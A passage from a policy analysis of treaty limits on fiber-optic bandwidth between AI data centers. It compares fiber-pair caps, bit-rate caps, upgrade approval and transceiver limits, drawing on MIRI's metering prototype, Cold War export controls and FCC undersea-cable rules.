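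$$N_{\text{allowed}} = \left\lfloor \frac{L}{C_{\text{ref}}} \right\rfloor$$

Here $L$ is the bandwidth limit in each direction, $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference capacity per fiber pair, and the brackets mean rounding down. With a limit of 500 Tb/s, the three reference capacities below give very different counts.

| Reference capacity per pair | 500 Tb/s divided by it | Pairs allowed | Capacity of those pairs |
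|---|---|---|---|
| 25.6 Tb/s | 19.53 | 19 | 486.4 Tb/s |
| 38.4 Tb/s | 13.02 | 13 | 499.2 Tb/s |
| 76.8 Tb/s | 6.51 | 6 | 460.8 Tb/s |

In the last row, rounding takes away 8% of the owner's allowance. It also means that a small change in the reference, from 38.4 to 38.5 Tb/s, would reduce the owner's allowance from 13 pairs to 12, so companies would have reason to dispute even the first decimal place. If the limit is lower than the capacity of one pair, the formula allows zero pairs, which bans the link.

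### Choosing the reference capacity

If the reference is the link's lit capacity, an owner with standard equipment, which carries 25.6 Tb/s per pair, is allowed 19 pairs. The owner could then upgrade every pair to 76.8 Tb/s and carry 1,459 Tb/s in total, almost three times the limit. Owners would also have a reason to keep slow equipment until the regulator had set the number of pairs.

Using potential capacity prevents this, but it leaves owners with older equipment well below the treaty's intended limit. Six pairs at 25.6 Tb/s carry only 154 Tb/s, less than a third of that limit. Potential capacity is still the better reference, because these owners can raise their capacity by buying new transceivers, while a regulator who chose lit capacity couldn't easily take back the extra pairs.

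The reference should also depend on distance. A regulator who used 38.4 Tb/s for a C-band link of less than 100 km would allow 13 pairs. Huawei reached 56 Tb/s per fiber over such a distance, and at that rate the 13 pairs could carry 728 Tb/s.

When the reference rises, owners must disconnect some fibers already in use. Suppose a company has 19 pairs running at 25.6 Tb/s each, and the regulator raises the reference to 38.4 Tb/s. The company must disconnect six pairs, which cuts its capacity from 486 to 333 Tb/s until it upgrades the other 13. If the treaty let owners keep the pairs they already had, the link could still grow to 1,459 Tb/s.

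A grace period would spare the company the sudden loss, but the company could upgrade all 19 pairs before disconnecting any and run them at a total of 730 Tb/s until the deadline. The treaty could prevent this by making owners disconnect one old pair for every two they upgrade. Two pairs at 38.4 Tb/s have the same capacity as three at 25.6 Tb/s, so total capacity would stay level during the upgrade. The disconnected strands would still be in the ground, so inspectors would have to seal their ends and return to check the seals.

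### How much excess builds up between reviews

Between reviews, the number of pairs stays fixed while their potential capacity grows. If capacity grows at a yearly rate $g$, after $t$ years it exceeds the intended limit by a fraction $(1+g)^t - 1$. The table uses the two growth rates estimated earlier, 10% for better C-band equipment and 16% for a line that also adds the L band. It ignores rounding.

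| Years since the last review | Excess at 10% a year | Excess at 16% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% (550 Tb/s) | 16% (580 Tb/s) |
| 2 | 21% (605 Tb/s) | 35% (673 Tb/s) |
| 3 | 33% (666 Tb/s) | 56% (780 Tb/s) |
| 5 | 61% (805 Tb/s) | 110% (1,050 Tb/s) |

To keep the excess below 20%, the regulator would have to review the reference every 1.9 years at the lower rate and every 1.2 years at the higher one. Reviewing it only every five years could let the permitted traffic double.

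The regulator could instead set the reference to the capacity it expects at the end of the interval. At 16% annual growth over five years, the reference would rise from 76.8 Tb/s to 161 Tb/s, which allows three pairs. The link would stay within the 500 Tb/s limit if the forecast held, but it would start at 230 Tb/s, less than half the limit.

Capacity on any one link also rises in jumps, so it is better to hold a review when new equipment goes on sale than on fixed dates. A technical body could test each new generation on standard routes of, say, 100 and 1,000 km and publish a new reference for each distance.

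MIRI's draft agreement includes institutions that could do this. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body to coordinate restrictions and verification. The draft allows thresholds for training compute to change after the agreement takes effect, and it requires only a small number of parties to agree to a change so that the council can act quickly.

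But if the council couldn't agree on a new reference, the old one would stay in force and the fiber cap would keep loosening, so a party that wanted a looser cap would only have to delay. To prevent this, drafters could make the reference rise automatically unless the council chose another figure. Owners with new equipment would then lose fibers even in years when the equipment on sale hadn't improved. That would be unfair to them, but it would give both sides a reason to negotiate.

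### Peak or average traffic

A cap in bits per second needs no reference capacity, and nobody has to disconnect fibers when equipment improves. But it must specify the period over which inspectors average the traffic, because training traffic comes in bursts.

In Epoch AI's hypothetical run, each link carries 1,152 terabits of gradients after every 4.8 seconds of computing. At 5.3 Pb/s, the exchange takes about a quarter of a second. Averaged over the whole step, the traffic is 229 Tb/s, so a 500 Tb/s cap on average traffic would let the run proceed at full speed. A 500 Tb/s cap on peak traffic would stretch each exchange to 2.3 seconds and, if the chips had to wait for it, lengthen training by almost half.

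A limit $L$ averaged over a window of $W$ seconds allows $L \times W$ bits to pass at any speed. A burst of $G$ bits therefore passes without delay if

$$W \geq \frac{G}{L} = \frac{1{,}152\ \text{Tb}}{500\ \text{Tb/s}} \approx 2.3\ \text{s}$$

The window would have to be well below 2.3 seconds to slow this run. Smaller models send smaller bursts, so slowing them would require a shorter one. Even a strict peak limit would do little to slow a developer who spread the exchange over the time the chips spend computing gradients, because the exchange would then need as little as 360 Tb/s.

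A long window is useful for a different purpose, restricting low-communication training. With this kind of training, the same sites might exchange data only once in 500 steps, or every 40 minutes. That averages 0.48 Tb/s, about a thousandth of the example limit. A quota on total daily traffic could restrict this training only if it were below about 5,200 terabytes a day in each direction, and ordinary copying between two large data centers could easily exceed that.

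### Ways to check the bit rate

The simplest check is to add up the transceivers' rated speeds, which gives the most the link can carry. A cap checked this way in effect limits the installed optics. The other methods measure or control the traffic itself.

Network switches keep a running total of the bytes that pass through each port. Software can read these port counters at regular intervals and divide the increase by the elapsed time to get the average rate. The inspector learns how much data passed but nothing about its content. The average does not show bursts shorter than the interval.

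A rate limiter delays or discards traffic above a set speed. It enforces the cap directly, so the inspector only needs to know that the limiter is genuine and that no traffic bypasses it.

A network tap copies the traffic for a verifier to examine. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe a version that logs the text entering and leaving an AI server, then runs the same requests on another cluster to check that they produce the same output. Two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototypes with physical taps. A tap can help show what the data is for, which the other methods can't, but it gives the verifier much more access to a company's secrets.

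Measuring the light in the fiber is a poor substitute for any of these. A coherent transceiver sends symbols continuously, even when it has no data to carry, and modern line systems fill unused channels with artificial noise. An almost idle fiber can therefore look the same as a full one to an instrument that measures only the spectrum.

### What MIRI's prototype measured

The best evidence on counters and limiters comes from a much smaller network. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher, connected two test machines by a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A program on each machine reported the byte counters to a database every 15 seconds. The researchers ran several kinds of work and compared the traffic each produced between the machines.

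| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2–3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training, during an exchange | 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
| Generating images, at the peaks | 700 kB/s |
| Generating text | About 10 kB/s |

One proposal calls for an alert when traffic exceeds 1 megabyte per second (MB/s), or 8 megabits per second, and a second alert when it exceeds 2 gigabytes in an hour. For steady traffic, the hourly limit is stricter because it averages 0.56 MB/s. For a system that blocks traffic instead of only reporting it, the proposal is a hard limit of 1 MB/s.

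The thresholds suit this test cluster but might be too low for a commercial one. The researchers estimate that a group of 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, would need about 1.4 MB/s for customers' requests and answers. This exceeds the hard limit, though their procedure lets a company negotiate a higher one. Loading a model onto the machines also exceeds the limit, so the researchers suggest exempting rare bursts or sending the model through a server that the verifier trusts.

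The alert caught the low-communication run because its exchanges stood out from inference. The hard limit alone would have been less effective, because the run sent only about 100 gigabytes in total, which takes roughly 28 hours at 1 MB/s. The ordinary run's 10 terabytes would take 116 days. The limit works better against a larger model such as DeepSeek-R1, for which a single exchange of gradients is 1.34 terabytes and would take more than two weeks.

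Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their system "trivially spoofable". They think an average developer could easily falsify the figures, since the company under inspection runs the software on its own machines and controls both the measurement and the report. The prototype also monitored only the main network connection and the links inside each machine. A company could hide short bursts between the 15-second readings until the hourly alert detected them, or use an unmonitored management network. A tamper-resistant chip that signs the readings or a meter owned by the verifier would help, but the project included neither.

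### From megabits between servers to petabits between sites

The example limit of 500 Tb/s is 62.5 million times the prototype's hard limit, and at that scale a threshold no longer separates training from inference. Between the test machines, training produced about 200,000 times as much traffic as text generation, so a limit anywhere in a wide range could separate them. But a link between sites mixes backups, training data, copies of models and customers' requests. Low-communication training of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would add an average of 0.48 Tb/s if the sites exchanged data once every 500 steps, or a steady 10 Tb/s if they exchanged one of 24 fragments of the model at every step. Even 10 Tb/s is only 2% of the limit and could easily pass for ordinary variation in traffic.

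At these speeds, a small percentage error in measurement is also a large amount of traffic. One percent of 500 Tb/s is 5 Tb/s, or 200 times the 25 Gb/s at which MIRI's draft agreement treats two groups of chips as one cluster. One percent of the 48 Pb/s link that Meta gives as an example is 480 Tb/s.

The 15-second readings would also be too slow. Epoch AI's run completes about three steps in that time and sends one set of gradients per step, so the counters would show an average of roughly 230 Tb/s. The report would put the link at less than half its limit, even though each burst was more than ten times the limit.

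A full tap would be impractical because a 500 Tb/s link carries 5.4 million terabytes a day in each direction. The verifier could keep only a small sample. Sampling can reveal what most of the traffic is, but a developer could encrypt the rest or mix gradients into it.

Copying the 72-trillion-parameter model takes 2.3 seconds at 500 Tb/s, so the treaty needs no exemption for loading models. The verifier also has fewer places to guard, because all traffic to another site leaves through the rooms where the long-distance fibers end. A limit between servers would require a trustworthy monitor on every machine in the building.

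A link between sites needs 625 ports of 800 Gb/s at each end to carry 500 Tb/s, and 60,000 to carry 48 Pb/s. If the cap equals the total speed of the connected ports, the owner can exceed it only by connecting more, so counting ports may be easier than metering traffic. In practice, a direct cap on such a link is therefore likely to be enforced by checking equipment, with traffic measurements as a supplement.

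### Bit-rate limits on exported fiber equipment

A cap fixed in bits per second becomes tighter as ordinary traffic grows, and companies press the government to raise it, whereas a cap on the number of fibers permits more traffic as each fiber carries more. Mauldin forecasts that international bandwidth will grow 24% a year. If ordinary traffic between two sites grew at that rate, a cap set at twice today's traffic would begin to restrict it after about three years.

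Governments have tried capping fiber equipment by bit rate before. In 1949 the United States and its allies formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union and other communist countries. In May 1990, the White House proposed letting Eastern Europe buy fiber equipment that ran at up to 156 megabits per second (Mb/s), according to *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Modifications of Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1990). Buyers would have to declare authorized uses and accept inspections. The proposal did not extend this access to the Soviet Union.

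The United States opposed easing the limits for the former Soviet republics until March 1992. *Allies Ease Curbs on Fiber Optics to Ex-Soviet States* (1992) attributes this to American intelligence agencies, which argued that fiber would make eavesdropping harder. The allies then agreed in outline to allow medium-speed systems between cities. Tech Monitor describes an American proposal that would have allowed medium-capacity links among the new states and faster ones to the rest of the world, but kept restrictions on cables near military and nuclear sites.

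By 1994 the dispute was over equipment four times as fast as in the 1990 proposal. Odessey (1994), in *U.S. Still Seeks to Restrict High-Tech Telecom Exports*, reports that COCOM had agreed to let its members export cable that could carry 30,000 telephone calls at once, but still controlled the 623 Mb/s equipment needed to make good use of it. The allies were therefore relying on controls on the equipment at the ends of the cable to limit how much it could carry.

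That control failed because other countries sold the same equipment. AT&T complained that Israel, which was not a member of COCOM, was already supplying China. In January 1994 the Commerce Department confirmed that the equipment was available abroad, and American law then required the government either to persuade the other suppliers to restrict it or to drop its own controls. COCOM dissolved at the end of March. In April, the United States let exporters sell most telecommunications equipment to civilian buyers in Russia without prior approval, according to *Deregulating Dual-Use Exports to Russia* (Tarlowe, 1994).

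The Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations* (1994), published in May, still listed transmission equipment faster than 45 Mb/s. They kept the license requirement for military buyers while the government negotiated with other suppliers. For civilian buyers in Russia, the limit stopped mattering about three months after the Commerce Department's finding. The regulations don't include the date the 45 Mb/s limit began, and none of these documents includes the figure that applied to the Soviet Union itself before 1991.

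The same regulations had a control similar to a link cap, which covered equipment for connecting computers to one another at more than 80 MB/s (640 Mb/s), though civilian buyers could expect approval up to 400 MB/s. They also listed laser equipment that used coherent transmission, several wavelengths on one fiber, or optical amplification, at any bit rate. Those techniques produced most of the later growth in fiber capacity, and every long link between AI data centers now uses all of them.

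### Rewriting the limits on computers

American limits on exported computers changed even more often. The government measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required an export license for computers above a threshold. The table shows the threshold for civilian buyers in Russia. From 1996, the same threshold also applied to civilian buyers in China, India and about 50 other countries.

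| Period | Threshold | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Until February 1994 | 67 MTOPS | – |
| February to April 1994 | 260 MTOPS | About 2 months |
| April 1994 to January 1996 | 1,000 MTOPS | 21 months |
| January 1996 to July 1999 | 7,000 MTOPS | 3½ years |
| July 1999 to August 2000 | Two further levels | 6 to 7 months each |
| August 2000 to January 2002 | 28,000, then 85,000 MTOPS | 16 months together |
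| From January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | – |

The 1994 figures come from Tarlowe, and most of the later ones from GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) gives the increase from 85,000 to 190,000. From January 1996 to January 2002, the threshold rose 27-fold, or 73% a year.

The president justified the changes of 1999 and 2000 by citing the "extraordinarily rapid rate of technological change" in computing. The government also believed that computers at the old levels had become too common to control. A 1998 law required a report to Congress on each change, covering foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security. The president still raised the threshold three times in the 13 months from July 1999, and GAO found the reports for the two increases of 2000 inadequate.

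Fiber capacity grows far more slowly than computer performance did, so a reference capacity for an indexed cap should need smaller corrections. A direct cap would instead face pressure from growth in companies' traffic, which could be much faster. To last, a direct cap would need criteria, set in advance, for when to raise it. Otherwise, each increase in ordinary traffic would become an argument for a higher limit, even if joint training had become no less dangerous.

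GAO's main objection was that buyers could get around the threshold by linking many smaller computers. In 2000, clusters built from readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the level that required a license. A link cap has the same weakness if it applies to each cable or port separately. The cap has to cover the total between two sites, including traffic that passes through a third site.

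Government and industry experts also told GAO that MTOPS had become an invalid measure, because it handled new processor designs badly and ignored clustering. By 2006 the government had replaced it with weighted teraflops, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Bits per second could also become outdated, because low-communication methods allow more joint training with the same traffic. A review of optical equipment would not reveal that change.

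## Requiring approval for equipment upgrades

A treaty could keep the number of fibers fixed and require the owner to get consent before any change that raises their capacity. Lightwave's *SEA-ME-WE 5 upgrades to 100-Gbps technology via Ciena’s GeoMesh Extreme* describes an upgrade that would need consent, in which new terminal equipment raised an undersea cable's capacity from 24 to more than 36 Tb/s on the same three fiber pairs. IEEE ComSoc's *C&W Networks Upgrades Pan Caribbean Submarine Cable Networks with Ciena* (2022) reports a larger increase, tenfold to over 32 Tb/s, on a cable linking the United States with Colombia and Jamaica. A fiber cap alone would not have required either owner to report the upgrade.

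### Changes the rule has to cover

An owner can raise the capacity of a capped link in several ways, and some are much easier to notice than others.

| Change | Possible effect on capacity | What an inspector could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing transceivers | 1.5 times, from standard 400 Gb/s modules to the best 1.6 Tb/s equipment | New modules, sometimes in the old chassis |
| Adding wavelengths in empty channels | In proportion to the number added | More modules and cabling at both ends |
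| Adding L-band equipment | About double | New units at both ends and, on some older lines, in every hut |
| Replacing amplifiers | About 5% for each decibel of noise removed | Crews and new units in the huts |
| Changing settings, software or licenses | Up to fourfold with some transceivers | Nothing outside the management software |

The amplifier figure comes from the GN model, for a link with an SNR of 15. The owner gets that increase in capacity only by also raising the transceivers' bit rate, so a new amplifier does little by itself.

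Transceiver upgrades can be hard to spot. Ciena advertises that its 1.6 Tb/s transceivers double the capacity of each wavelength in chassis its customers already own. An inspector would see the same chassis as before and would have to read the model numbers on the modules inside to notice the change. Software upgrades leave no physical trace. For example, some manufacturers sell hardware with part of its capacity locked and unlock the rest when the customer buys a license.

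### When the bit rate is a setting

Many coherent transceivers are programmable. The one in Ciena's *WaveLogic 5 Extreme* can run at anything from 200 to 800 Gb/s. The operator chooses how many bits each symbol carries and, within limits, how many symbols the transceiver sends per second. Higher bit rates work over shorter distances. Ciena's next generation of transceivers has symbol rates from 67 to 200 GBd, according to the company's *Quest for Bits* (2025). Ciena expected them to reach 1.6 Tb/s over several hundred kilometers, 1.2 Tb/s across the Atlantic and 1 Tb/s across the Pacific.

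Operators can also run a transceiver more slowly than the route allows, for extra safety margin or because they don't need the capacity yet. Suppose a company has six fiber pairs with 24 wavelengths on each, all set to 800 Gb/s. The link carries 115.2 Tb/s each way. If the route is short enough for 1.6 Tb/s per wavelength and the transceivers support it, the company can double the total to 230.4 Tb/s by changing a software setting.

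A model's capabilities may also change after it goes on sale. When Ciena announced the WaveLogic 5 Extreme in 2019, its symbol rate ranged from 60 to 95 GBd. Gazettabyte later gave the range as 71.0 to 106.9 GBd and expected similar improvements to the WaveLogic 6. It is unclear whether transceivers already in customers' networks gained the higher rate or only later units did. The top symbol rate rose by 12.5%, but because the product kept its name, a regulator with a list of approved models would have had no reason to check. The higher rate adds capacity to a full fiber only if the channels have room to spare.

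The rule therefore has to approve an amount of capacity as well as a list of equipment. One option is to count each transceiver at its current setting. The regulator would then need continuous access to the management software, because a company could raise the rate for a training run and lower it before the next visit. It is better to count the highest rate each transceiver could reach:

$$C_{\text{approved}} = \sum_i r_i^{\max}$$

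Here $r_i^{\max}$ is the highest bit rate that transceiver $i$ can sustain on that route with its current software, and the sum covers one direction of traffic. The link in the example would count as 230.4 Tb/s from the first day, whatever its settings.

Taking $r^{\max}$ from the data sheet would overstate the capacity of long routes, since a 1.6 Tb/s transceiver can't send 1.6 Tb/s across the Pacific. But the owner has a reason to understate a route's capacity. Inspectors could check the owner's claim by asking the owner to raise a few wavelengths in different parts of the spectrum to the next setting and watching the error rate.

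### From inventory to inspection

The owner first submits a baseline inventory of every transceiver, multiplexer and amplifier on the capped fibers, with its model and software version, and the regulator calculates the approved capacity. The baseline date should fall before the treaty's freeze is announced, because owners who know that capacity will freeze in January will rush to upgrade in December. Freezing capacity at existing levels would also be unfair to owners with old equipment, since one company might be held to 9.6 Tb/s per fiber while its neighbor is allowed 76.8 Tb/s. Drafters could avoid this by giving comparable links the same approved capacity.

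An owner who wants to change equipment then applies, stating which units will go where and what they will replace. For example, a company with six fiber pairs, each carrying 64 wavelengths of 400 Gb/s, might apply to switch each pair to 24 wavelengths of 1.6 Tb/s. The regulator would calculate that the link's capacity would rise from 153.6 to 230.4 Tb/s, an increase of 50%.

The regulator can approve the increase, refuse it, or ask the company to offset it. The company could offset it as it would under an indexed cap, by upgrading four pairs and disconnecting the other two, which would keep the total at 153.6 Tb/s. Inspectors would then compare the installed modules and software with the application, seal the unused strands, and return later unannounced.

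The number of applications depends on whether a company must file for each connection or once for a whole deployment. Gage reports that Ciena's customers are deploying tens of thousands of connections between AI sites in short periods. The FCC, the US communications regulator, estimates that a company takes 11 hours on average to complete a filing on its forms for undersea cables, or 71 hours with the standard security questions. At 11 hours each, separate applications for 20,000 connections would take 220,000 hours, or about 110 people working for a year. A single application for the whole deployment would take one person about two weeks, even at 71 hours.

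The caseload looks manageable if each project needs only one application. If a treaty covered 100 links and each got new hardware every three years, the regulator would receive about 33 hardware applications a year. Two software updates a year on each link would add 200 more. The regulator could review each software release once for everyone who uses it, which matters because a popular model can have many units in use. Ciena, for example, had shipped more than 100,000 WaveLogic 5 Extreme transceivers by November 2023. Inspections would probably take more staff than deciding on applications.

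Software updates also fix security holes, and operators can't wait three months to install those fixes. If the manufacturer certifies that a release leaves the available bit rates and symbol rates unchanged, the owner could install it after notifying the regulator. Only releases that add faster settings or improve reach would need approval.

Repairs need an exemption too. A replacement should count as like-for-like if its highest usable rate is no greater than that of the failed unit. Manufacturers eventually stop making old models, so the only available spare may be faster. Replacing one 400 Gb/s transceiver with an 800 Gb/s one could raise the capacity of the 153.6 Tb/s link by as much as 0.4 Tb/s, or about 0.3%. The treaty could let repairs raise capacity by a total of up to 1% before the owner has to apply for approval. Without such a limit, a company could gradually upgrade the whole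 link by calling each upgrade a repair.

### Undersea terminals as a precedent

The United States already reviews equipment changes on some undersea cables. Anyone who lands or operates a cable between the United States and another country needs a license from the FCC. Team Telecom, a group made up of the Departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security, may review the application first, and it often asks the company to sign a security agreement. Two examples of how approval works are the written assurances Pacific Carriage Limited (2020) gave for the Southern Cross cables and the U.S. Department of Justice's *National Security Agreement* with Google, which covers the Pacific Light cable between the United States and Taiwan.

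Both companies must list their "principal equipment" with model or version numbers. This equipment includes terminals, modulators, amplifiers and the software that runs them. The companies must also give notice before any maintenance or replacement that changes the equipment's "quantum, function, configuration, operation, or location".

| | Southern Cross | Google |
|---|---|---|
| First equipment list | Within 45 days | Within 60 days |
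| Notice before a change | 45 days | 15 days |
| Government's decision | Within 90 days of notice | Within 30 days of notice |
| Report after an emergency repair, if advance notice was impracticable | Within 10 days | Within 10 days |

If the government disapproves, the company can't install or upgrade the equipment until the two sides resolve the objection. The government can take longer than the table suggests, because time spent waiting for information it has requested doesn't count toward the deadline.

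The agreements took much longer to reach than these deadlines allow. Southern Cross applied for its new cable in August 2019 and signed its assurances 11 months later, in July 2020. The FCC referred Google's application to Team Telecom in September 2020, and the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Meta win U.S. security agency backing for Pacific cable* (2021) reported the agreement 15 months later, in December 2021.

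The aim was security, not limiting capacity. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Team Telecom Recommends FCC Grant Google and Meta Licenses for Undersea Cable* describes the purpose as protecting Americans' data and diversifying connections across the Pacific. Google must tell the government about certain internal notices of capacity upgrades within five days and discuss them on request, but that clause doesn't require consent. The Southern Cross assurances cover the two original cables, and their owner announced the latest upgrade to them in 2025. Officials could have objected to a supplier or its software, but the assurances set no capacity limit.

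Agreements with a cable's owners can also fail to cover the customers who use it. A customer can lease a dark fiber and attach its own terminals. In NTIA's *Reply Comments of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (2025), the Team Telecom departments warn that such a customer may have a connection comparable to a cable owner's, without a license or any review. The FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) ordered a one-time survey to find out how many companies own or operate terminals on licensed cables. The FCC's *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), a draft published in June, still described the survey as planned for the near future. A treaty's baseline inventory would have to include customers' equipment.

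The FCC voted that same month to license the owners and operators of these terminals. According to Akin's *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* (2026), they get a license automatically unless they have ties to a foreign adversary or a record of certain violations. They must report their capacity every year but don't need consent to increase it. Some of the rules took effect in September 2026, but the FCC delayed many others indefinitely (FCC, 2026).

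### What approval gains and what it costs

An approval requirement applies when an upgrade would make capacity jump. It also restricts much of the spare capacity that owners have when a fiber cap takes effect. Under such a rule, for example, Southern Cross would have needed consent in 2013 to add the transceivers for its unused capacity. The rule covers techniques its drafters did not foresee, because it applies to any increase in capacity.

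The obvious drawback of requiring approval is delay. *Modernizing Subsea Cable Oversight*, by the trade association TIA, reports that licensing a new undersea cable took about nine months five years earlier and well over three years in some recent cases. Equipment changes should be quicker to review than whole cables, but one late decision could hold up an entire deployment if the network can't start without its full capacity. Companies can avoid most of the delay by applying for approval when they order the equipment. Some manufacturers are quoting delivery dates in 2028, so a 90-day review would finish long before their equipment arrived.

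Letting a company start before approval works less well for a capacity limit than for a security review. While the Pacific Light cable was still under review, the Justice Department agreed to let Google operate the Taiwan segment for six months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Clears on Google’s Application to the Federal Communications Commission*. Six months would be more than enough to finish Epoch AI's hypothetical 100-day training run. Similarly, if a company could start using new equipment after 45 days' notice while the regulator had 90 days to decide, it could complete almost half the run before a refusal. Under a link cap, the company would have to wait for a decision before installing anything that added capacity.

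Officials might also use their discretion badly. INCOMPAS (2025), another trade association, asked the FCC for "clear, bright-line rules tied to clearly identified risks" and preferred that terminal owners notify the FCC rather than need a license. In a treaty, leniency is at least as much of a concern, because each government would be judging its own companies and would have reasons to approve their requests. Publishing a maximum capacity for each link would largely solve both problems, since the regulator would approve any change within that limit and refuse any other. But the rule would then be a cap in bits per second, which inspectors would verify by checking the equipment. Approval without a published limit is more flexible, but it gives the other parties to a treaty little basis for challenging a government's decisions.

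Applications reveal a company's suppliers, routes and expansion plans. Team Telecom keeps this information confidential and, where the law allows, exempts it from public-records requests. That protects the company from its competitors, but a treaty partner would still need some evidence that the rule was working. The national regulator could share only each link's approved capacity and any change to it, though a rival government would still learn which sites the company was expanding.

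Ordinary traffic is harder to handle, because refusing an upgrade restricts it along with any training. If ordinary traffic grew as fast as Mauldin's forecast for international bandwidth, companies would keep submitting well-documented requests. A regulator who approved them all would let capacity grow faster than the 10% to 16% a year that the rule was meant to stop.

The regulator could approve extra capacity on condition that the company use it only for ordinary traffic, such as backups. Any wavelength can carry gradients as easily as backups, so the new transceivers would have to connect to switches that have no path to the training chips. Inspectors could trace the cables from the transceivers to those switches, but a single connection elsewhere in the building between the switches and the training network would give the chips access to the extra capacity.

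## Capping the installed optics

A treaty could also cap the number of transceivers on a link or the total of their rated bit rates. A transceiver's rated bit rate is the highest rate it can carry at any setting. Under either cap, an owner could replace equipment without asking for consent, as long as the link stayed within its limit.

The number of transceivers is a poor unit for a cap. Between 2010 and 2024, the fastest transceiver on sale went from 100 Gb/s to 1.6 Tb/s, a 16-fold increase, while the C-band capacity of a fiber rose only fourfold. The traffic allowed under a fixed cap on transceivers therefore grew about 22% a year, doubling every three and a half years, compared with every seven years under a fixed cap on fibers using only the C band.

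### One link under different limits

A link from the 100 Gb/s era might have ten fiber pairs with 96 wavelengths on each, giving it 96 Tb/s each way and 960 transceivers at each end. Drafters could freeze it by limiting it to ten pairs, to 960 transceivers at each end, or to 96 Tb/s of rated capacity each way. All three limits permit the same traffic at first. The table shows what each permits after the owner installs 1.6 Tb/s transceivers, of which 24 fill the C band on each pair and 48 fill the C and L bands.

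| Limit | Traffic permitted each way | Transceivers at each end | Fiber pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pairs, C band only | 384 Tb/s | 240 | 10 |
| 10 pairs, C and L bands | 768 Tb/s | 480 | 10 |
| 960 transceivers, any number of pairs | 1,536 Tb/s | 960 | 40, or 20 with the L band |
| 96 Tb/s of rated capacity | 96 Tb/s | 60 | 3, or 2 with the L band |

The 1,536 Tb/s figure assumes that the owner has spare fiber, which is plausible when a single cable often holds 288 pairs.

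The gap between the first and third rows is wider with standard 1.6 Tb/s pluggable modules, because only 16 of them fit in the C band. Ten pairs would carry 256 Tb/s, but 960 modules would still carry 1,536 Tb/s over 60 pairs.

A limit on rated capacity doesn't erode in this way, because a faster transceiver uses more of the allowance. The owner would still have a reason to upgrade, since 60 transceivers take up much less space than 960.

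### Combining limits

If a treaty imposes several limits at once, the strictest one determines how much the link can carry:

$$C_{\max} = \min(N c,\; K r,\; L)$$

Here $N$ is the permitted number of fiber pairs, $c$ is the capacity of each pair, $K$ is the permitted number of transceivers at each end, $r$ is the bit rate of each transceiver, and $L$ is the limit on rated capacity.

Adding a limit of 960 transceivers to the ten-pair cap changes nothing on ordinary fiber, because ten pairs with both bands full use only 480. The limit would matter if the owner laid multi-core cable, because ten pairs of four-core strands have room for 1,920 transceivers, or 3,072 Tb/s. The limit would halve that.

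Combining a fiber cap with a limit on rated capacity is more useful, because the fiber cap limits how much an owner can gain by cheating. With ten pairs, an owner who hid extra transceivers from inspectors could reach 384 Tb/s, or 768 Tb/s with the L band. Suppose the treaty made the owner seal seven pairs when upgrading to 1.6 Tb/s optics. The other three have room for 72 transceivers in the C band, so hidden transceivers could raise traffic to at most 115.2 Tb/s, 20% above the limit. Adding the L band would double that maximum, so inspectors would also have to watch for L-band equipment.

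New AI links suit this combination. Acacia estimates that links between AI sites need 14 times the bandwidth of ordinary links between cloud data centers. It reports that some operators now plan capacity by whole fibers instead of single wavelengths. A fiber pair that is already full has no free channel for a hidden transceiver.

### Which transceivers count

A data center contains huge numbers of optical transceivers, and most of them send data only within the building. The cap should count only those whose light enters a fiber leaving the site. Otherwise, it would count the same traffic again at every step inside the building.

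Short-reach and coherent transceivers can be hard to tell apart. Older designs put coherent transceivers in their own chassis, but Converge Digest reports that links between AI data centers increasingly use coherent transceivers plugged directly into routers and switches. A set of Cisco slides, *400G, 800G, and Terabit Pluggable Optics* (Nowell and Roberts, 2026), shows a router with 32 ports of 1.6 Tb/s. Sixteen ports hold short-reach modules that face the data center, and sixteen hold coherent modules that together fill the C band of one fiber pair. Both kinds fit the same ports, so a technician can swap one for the other in minutes.

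An inspector can still put an upper bound on the link's capacity without identifying any module. A router that only passes traffic between the data center and the outside can't send out more than it takes in, so it can use at most half of its total port speed for outgoing traffic. For this router that is 25.6 Tb/s, so a link carrying 96 Tb/s would need at least four. The bound is loose if the routers also carry ordinary traffic to other places.

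### Checking the modules

Inspectors could start with the routers' records. OIF's *CMIS* (2025) describes a standard interface through which a router reads a module's manufacturer, part number, serial number and capabilities. The owner could export a full list from the management software, and inspectors could compare it with the declared inventory.

But owners can change this information. According to Carritech, an optics supplier, a reprogramming device can rewrite the identification fields in seconds. Operators do this legitimately, so that one stock of spares works in routers from several manufacturers. In *Programmable SFP+ Transcievers*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, Kriewitz (2016) adds that some manufacturers protect the memory with a password, while others leave it open or give customers the password on request. Kriewitz was discussing 10 Gb/s modules, and coherent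 modules may be harder to alter.

Printed labels are not much better. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* describes a years-long operation that sold counterfeit Cisco network equipment. *Counterfeit Cisco gear ended up in US military bases* reports that the equipment's fake serial numbers were often ones Cisco had already used. A central register could catch some of these fakes, because the same number would appear twice. Inspectors should also test a sample of modules at their highest rates, since the name on a module doesn't prove its speed.

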